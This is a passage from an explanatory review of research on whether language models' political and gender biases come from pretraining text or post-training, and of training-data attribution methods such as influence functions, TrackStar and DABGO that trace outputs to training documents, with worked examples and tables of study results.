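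The study concludes that this kind of political unfairness comes from pretraining and that post-training barely affects it. The evidence is good for prediction and translation, but predicting a party's speeches is different from agreeing with them. A model could easily predict a social-democratic manifesto and still argue against it when asked, so post-training could still change a model's answers considerably despite a near-perfect correlation in perplexity.

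### Swapping the post-training data

Comparing a base model with its chat version tests all of post-training at once. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a more informative design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two sets of example answers, Tulu 2 and Flan, using three random seeds for every combination. This design tests whether biases are more similar among models trained on the same example answers, as expected if the answers create them, or among versions of the same pretrained model, as expected if pretraining does.

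The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement rather than political or gender biases. One is the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. The researchers scored each model on all 32 biases and used the silhouette score to check how well the models fell into groups. This score is near 0 when models in the same group are no more alike than chance would produce, and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate.

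Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, and grouping them by the example answers they were trained on scored 0.028, little better than the 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on shared sets of example answers also grouped by pretrained model.

Pretraining mattered more, but even 0.104 is a low score, and most of the variation between models doesn't follow either grouping. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as training text, and any of these could make versions of the same model alike. Neither set of example answers was meant to change how models make judgements under uncertainty. Post-training may change political answers much more easily, since developers give examples of how to handle them.

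The same design would work well for studying political bias. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models on corpora with opposite slants, post-train each in two different ways, and measure whether the corpus or the post-training affected the answers more.

### How example answers set a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) varied only the post-training. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

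Llama 3 3B ended up with different stances depending on the dataset used for post-training. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The shifts matched the stances in the datasets. Among examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

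This is direct causal evidence that post-training can change a model's political answers. People usually choose these datasets to teach instruction following, not opinions. But support in Alpaca may reflect a general tendency to agree and sound positive. A model with that tendency would describe immigration favorably and might describe tax cuts just as favorably.

Preference training, the usual next step, mostly left these stances unchanged. In ordinary preference data, the better and worse answers tend to differ in style and length rather than in the side they take, so the model learns little about politics from them. In one exception, a method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization, a common method, changed the models' stances substantially. With pairs that favoured supportive answers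 on immigration, support rose by 53 points.

### Tilting a model by accident

These shifts can happen without a developer wanting a left-leaning assistant. One possible source is the people who write and rate answers. OpenAI's early raters were mostly young and had college degrees, and the tuned models in Santurkar and colleagues' study had moved towards the opinions of similar groups. The match is suggestive, but OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for the models it sold.

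Written principles could also shift a model's politics, even if they don't mention any policy. A developer might tell raters to prefer answers that are respectful and avoid stereotypes. In the training text, people who write that way about minorities probably also tend to favour particular policies on immigration or policing, so a model that learns to adopt their tone may also adopt some of their politics. Rozado suggests a mechanism of this kind but didn't test it.

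Synthetic data can pass a political lean from one company's model to another's. Many developers have trained models on ChatGPT's answers, and if those answers leaned left, the new models could inherit the lean. Training on WildChat made other models nearly as noncommittal as GPT-3.5, which shows how easily this could happen. Rozado doubts that copying explains the whole pattern, because every chat model he tested would have to have been trained on enough ChatGPT text to determine its politics.

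Even rewarding accuracy can have a political effect. In preference training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers so that the assistant can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four sets of facts about subjects such as science and everyday knowledge, and removed the few items that were explicitly political. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements.

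In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually bigger in larger models. The left-wing lean was strong on labour unions and also appeared on climate and energy. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-wing statements scored higher. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also gave left-wing statements higher scores overall.

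One explanation is that left-wing statements are more often true, which is arguable for some claims about climate change but makes little sense for opinions about unions. Another is style. If false statements in the training sets contained more negatives, for example, the reward model might give a lower score to any statement containing "not". The researchers tested this with a simple model that looks only at short runs of words, and style seemed to explain the result for just one of the four sets. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so it may also have made the left-wing ones more convincing.

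The most important explanation here involves both pretraining and post-training. The facts used to train the reward models contained almost no politics, so the models must have connected truth with left-wing statements through something they had already learned. Pythia's corpus, The Pile, includes a lot of scientific and academic writing. If such writing tends to state facts carefully and favour left-wing positions, a model trained to reward factual statements could also reward those positions. Comparing base and tuned models would then make post-training look responsible for a lean whose content came from the corpus.

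Fulay and colleagues didn't trace the effect to The Pile, and they tested reward models rather than finished assistants. Repeating the reward-model training on a base model pretrained on a different corpus would show whether the corpus matters.

### Deliberate correction and the hiring results

Developers also change models' political answers on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic now test their assistants for political bias and try to reduce it. Post-trained models decline to take sides more often than base models. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported posts by politicians from 23 countries. Post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

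Correcting bias in post-training makes it harder to judge the effect of the pretraining text from an assistant's answers. As Hafner argues about gender, post-training may only suppress what a model has learned from its corpus, perhaps only on the kinds of question the developer tested. This could be why chat models reject sexist statements but still pair women with the home in word-association tests.

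Gaebler and colleagues suspect that correction during post-training also explains why several chat models score women's résumés slightly higher than men's. Training a model to treat everyone equally should produce equal scores, so the correction must be uneven to produce a preference for women. Suppose a base model unfairly takes a point off 30% of women's résumés and 20% of men's, so that women score 0.1 points lower on average. If raters notice and penalise mainly the unfairness to women, post-training might cut the women's rate to 10% and leave the men's at 20%. Women would then score 0.1 points higher, even though no rater meant to favour them.

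If that is what happened, the hiring results show only that post-training can reverse the effect of traditional stereotypes in a setting where developers expect people to look for discrimination. They don't count against the claim that web text teaches models those stereotypes.

This account does not easily explain the lower scores that An and colleagues found for Black men. Developers worry about racial discrimination at least as much as sex discrimination, so a correction should have helped Black men too. Either the correction worked much better for gender than for race, or something else explains at least part of the pattern, such as what the training text says about Black men in particular.

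Testing base models on the same résumés would help show whether a preference for women comes from pretraining or post-training. Asking a base model for a score out of 100 would run into the usual problems, but researchers could use Haller and colleagues' method of showing the model a few dozen scored résumés before the one it rates. The example scores would have to be unrelated to the applicants' names, or the model could copy a bias from them. If base models scored women lower and their chat versions scored them higher, post-training would be the clear cause of the reversal. If base models already favoured women, the cause would have to be the pretraining text, perhaps the many web pages where employers say they want to hire more women.

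## Tracing a biased output to particular training documents

If base models turned out to favour women's résumés, attributing this to employers' diversity statements in the training data would still be a guess. Several methods are meant to replace such guesses with a list of the training documents that made an output more likely. They work well for word vectors but are much less reliable for large language models, where researchers have mostly tried them on factual outputs.

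### Removing one document at a time

Under the counterfactual meaning of "explain", the ideal test is to delete one document from the corpus, retrain the model, and measure how much less probable the output becomes. Ranking all the documents in a corpus means repeating this for each one. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours to train on four servers, so testing each of C4's 365 million documents would take those servers about 375,000 years.

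Even a small check of an attribution method takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small models learn grammar, retraining to check a method's results took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

More computing power wouldn't solve the whole problem. Nadkarni and colleagues found that training twice on identical text gives slightly different models. The effect of a single document is usually smaller than that difference, so a researcher would have to retrain many times with and without each document and compare the averages.

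### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training document, using only one trained model. The calculation starts from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text, so a more probable text has a lower loss. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all *n* training documents.

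Deleting a document takes its loss out of the average, which tilts the valley slightly. The tilt depends on the document's gradient, *b*, a list of how fast its loss rises as each parameter increases. How far the lowest point then moves depends on the curvature, *H*, a table describing how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The same tilt moves the lowest point a long way in a shallow valley and hardly at all in a narrow one. To account for this, researchers multiply by the inverse of the curvature, *H*⁻¹:

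*change in the parameters* ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹*b*

The remaining step is to work out how that change affects the output. If *a* is the gradient of the output's own loss, then

*influence* ≈ (1/*n*) × *a* · *H*⁻¹*b*

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the influence is positive, deleting the document would raise the output's loss, so the document had made the output more probable.

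Suppose a model with two parameters was trained on 1,000 documents and gives "he" a probability of 70% after "The engineer said". The gradient for that output is *a* = (2, 1). The curvature is 4 for one parameter and 0.5 for the other, and the two don't interact. One training document, an engineer's obituary, has the gradient *b* = (3, 0), and another, a football report, has (0, 1).

- Obituary: (2 × 3/4 + 1 × 0/0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0015
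- Football report: (2 × 0/4 + 1 × 1/0.5) / 1,000 = 0.002

Deleting the football report would therefore have a slightly larger effect than deleting the obituary, and would lower the probability of "he" from 70% to about 69.9%. Without the curvature, the obituary would have scored 6 and the report 1, which would rank them in the wrong order.

Tracing a bias requires comparing two outputs. A page about engineers might make both "he" and "she" more probable after "The engineer said", so the useful figure is the page's influence on "he" minus its influence on "she".

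The formula is accurate only near a minimum of the training loss where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. The curvature table is also too big to compute. For a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

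### Gender bias in word vectors

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* reports the clearest success. It applies influence functions to GloVe, the method that produced the vectors Caliskan and colleagues tested. The researchers trained vectors on 20 years of New York Times articles and measured how much more closely science words were associated with men than arts words were. The score was 1.14, a large effect. To make the influence calculation feasible, they treated some of GloVe's parameters as fixed. This split the Hessian, the matrix that describes the loss function's curvature, into one small block per word, so they needed only the blocks for words in the test.

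They checked the estimates by deleting groups of articles and training new vectors, because the effect of deleting a single article was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. They used two corpora, the newspaper and Simple English Wikipedia, and two tests, one of them about musical instruments and weapons. Predicted and actual changes matched almost perfectly, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and test. Of the 40 groups selected by the method, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random groups.

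A simpler method based on counting co-occurrences did much worse. Deleting the ten Simple Wikipedia articles it ranked highest reduced the gender score by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the influence method ranked highest.

Most of the newspaper articles that strengthened the bias were about male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

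Deleting 0.07% of the newspaper's articles reversed the bias, but this makes the bias look more concentrated than it is. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and both words were among the rarest in the test. A few articles can change a rare word's vector a lot, and because the score averages over short lists of words, a change to one word can noticeably move it. The associations of more common words changed less.

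The selected articles also affected word2vec, another way of making word vectors. When the researchers deleted the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the corpus, word2vec's bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter language model and all of C4. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each of the 365 million passages, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and approximately corrects it for curvature. It then scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise dominate the results. The index takes up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse it to trace any output by finding the passages whose gradients are most similar to the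 output's.

The team tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the city where a person died, and compared it with two search methods that don't use the model. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Gecko compares the meanings of texts.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage |
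|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. These passages can be very different. For example, when the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name.

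Gender bias is probably more like this guess than like a memorised fact. A model can learn to write "she" for nurses without reading any page that says nurses are women, so a search for sexist statements could miss most of the text that caused the bias.

The last column of the table favours TrackStar because both the method and the measure are based on how a passage would change the finished model. Further training on a passage may have little effect if the model already learned the fact from that passage early in training.

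### Removing what a keyword search finds

Nadkarni and colleagues showed that keyword search can find documents that affect what a model learns. Besides swapping pronouns near particular jobs, they used BM25, a keyword search method, to find the 1,000 documents in one stretch of OLMo 2 1B's training text that best matched each question in SciQ, a set of school science questions. They replaced these with unrelated documents and repeated the training. Accuracy on SciQ fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, compared with 25% for a simple baseline.

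The drop is large partly because the researchers tested only questions that the model had just learned to answer. They also replaced between 10.5% and 21.3% of the documents in the SciQ experiments. On MMLU, a broader exam, accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 76.0%. Choosing documents by meaning instead of keywords reduced SciQ accuracy less, to 59.4%.

As in their other experiments, earlier training text could explain some of what remained, but the search may also have missed relevant documents. That would be a bigger problem for research on bias, because a general tendency to side with the left has no distinctive vocabulary to search for. A science question shares unusual words with the pages that answer it. Court cases also have distinctive words, so Xu and colleagues could collect documents about each case by keyword.

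OLMoTrace, a public tool for the OLMo models, searches their training data for passages that match part of an answer word for word. These matches can show where a model might have memorised a slogan, such as the Chinese state phrases that Waight and colleagues tested. They are little help in explaining why a model wrote "he" instead of "she", since C4 alone contains each word hundreds of millions of times.

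### From facts to style

Writing style resembles bias more closely than a fact does, because a model usually learns style from many passages. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called DABGO on both style and facts. The method makes two copies of the trained model, one adjusted to give the generated text a higher probability and the other to give it a lower one. It then measures how well each copy predicts every training passage and ranks the passages by the difference. This relies on influence being equal in both directions, as in the formula above, where swapping *a* and *b* gives the same result.

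They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts, and had each generate sentences. To compare the tracing methods, they trained the model for one more step on the passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. The table gives the change in per cent.

| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literature, top passage | Literature, top 20 |
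|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For factual text, DABGO's top-ranked passage had a larger effect than its top 20 together. For literary text, the top 20 had almost five times the effect of the top one, which suggests that style comes from many passages. But the literary corpus had only 2 million tokens, and even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%.

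Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the selected passages. The generated text was less probable without the passages DABGO selected than without those the other methods selected, but they tried this with only a handful of texts. TrackStar may have done poorly partly because Berdoz and colleagues left out a correction that Chang and colleagues had found helpful.

DABGO would also take a lot of compute for a large model, because it has no reusable index and each new output requires two more passes through the whole corpus.

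### A test where the right documents are known

In most of these comparisons, nobody knows which documents a perfect method would find. Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where the answer is largely known. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus minus the sentences their filters identified as having a particular grammatical feature. If only the model trained on the full corpus could handle the feature, it must have learned the feature from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those near the top.

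One feature involves gender agreement, as in "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". For the largest model, at most 30% of the top ten sentences had this feature, compared with up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". Keyword search scored 100% on the gendered sentences because the correct and incorrect versions differ by one word. The influence methods' best result for facts was 35%.

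Many of the other sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it may help a model learn that boys go with male pronouns. But 22% of the top results for facts learned from Wikipedia were less helpful fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text.

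### Tracing assistants' answers and toxic text

Users see bias in the answers of finished assistants, so a useful method has to trace those answers back through post-training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. It uses a separate curvature for each training stage and assumes that post-training changes the parameters only slightly. In the two pairs of models they checked, the change was no more than 8% of the parameters' overall size.

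They applied the method to Dolly, an assistant with about 3 billion parameters built on a Pythia model. Dolly wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the most influence on that answer explains that they aren't a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century. An article criticising a stereotype could likewise rank as a top influence on a stereotyped answer, so counting how many of the top documents are sexist or left-wing would be a poor guide to what the model learned from them.

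Work on toxicity comes closer to bias. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents that most influenced toxic outputs reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

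Coalson and colleagues had much more success when they traced toxicity to individual tokens. They discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Whole documents may also be too large a unit for tracing gender bias, since a hospital's website might contain one sentence that calls a nurse "she" and hundreds that don't mention gender.

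### Why a leaning is harder to trace than a fact

A political leaning could depend on millions of documents, whereas a fact may depend on a few dozen. If C4 had the same proportions of political documents as Dolma 3, it would contain about 14 million left-leaning ones and 8 million right-leaning ones. If that surplus of 6 million caused a model's left lean, each of those documents would contribute, on average, one six-millionth of it. Retraining the model without one of them wouldn't reveal such a small effect, so nobody could check the ranking one document at a time, and deleting the top ten would make no noticeable difference.

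Researchers could instead add up the scores of a large group of documents, such as every page from one newspaper. But as Matlin and colleagues note, the sum doesn't equal the effect of removing the group. Suppose a model learns to associate unions with fair pay from two editorials, and either alone would be enough. Deleting one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, yet deleting both would remove the association. Political text contains a lot of this repetition because many writers make the same arguments.

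A leaning is also harder to define as an output than a fact, which usually has one correct answer, because a leaning appears only across many questions and the answers vary with the wording. Researchers could still use the influence formula by replacing the loss on one sentence with the average difference between the log-probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" across hundreds of political statements. But the documents they found would explain the model's score on that questionnaire, which might not match how it answers ordinary users.

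### Different methods select different documents

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text meaning and shared words. They further trained seven base models on each of five datasets, then used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

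Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 65% only when one was based on shared words and the other on meaning.

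The comparison used additional training data, mostly example answers and reading exercises, so disagreement could be larger or smaller for a web corpus. Some of the disagreement came from standard phrases in the prompts, which often skewed keyword search results. But if the families of methods also disagree this much about political text, one method might trace a model's lean to newspapers and another to Reddit. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

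### Which models researchers can study

All of these methods need the training corpus, and most need much more.

| Method | What it needs besides the output |
|---|---|
| BM25 and OLMoTrace | The corpus |
| DABGO | The corpus and the final parameters |
| TrackStar | The corpus, the final parameters and statistics that the training software records about typical gradients |
| Bao and colleagues' method | The parameters before and after post-training, and the data from both stages |
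| Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining | Saved checkpoints, the training software's internal state at each one, and the documents in their original order |

When a model's parameters are secret, researchers can sometimes compute attribution scores from a substitute model instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that a substitute trained on the same data gave scores similar to the original model's if it had the same general type of architecture, even at a different size. Substitutes with a different type of architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the original model's outputs. The researchers assumed full access to the training data throughout, because without it there are no documents to score.

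Outside researchers therefore can't use these methods on GPT, Claude or Gemini, though the companies could do so themselves. Researchers mostly can't use them on Llama and Qwen either, because the developers publish the parameters but not the pretraining corpora. They can use them on models with public corpora, such as Pythia and OLMo, and on models they train themselves. OLMo 3 is a particularly good candidate for work on political bias, because Ceron and colleagues have already measured the political lean of both its corpus and its base model.
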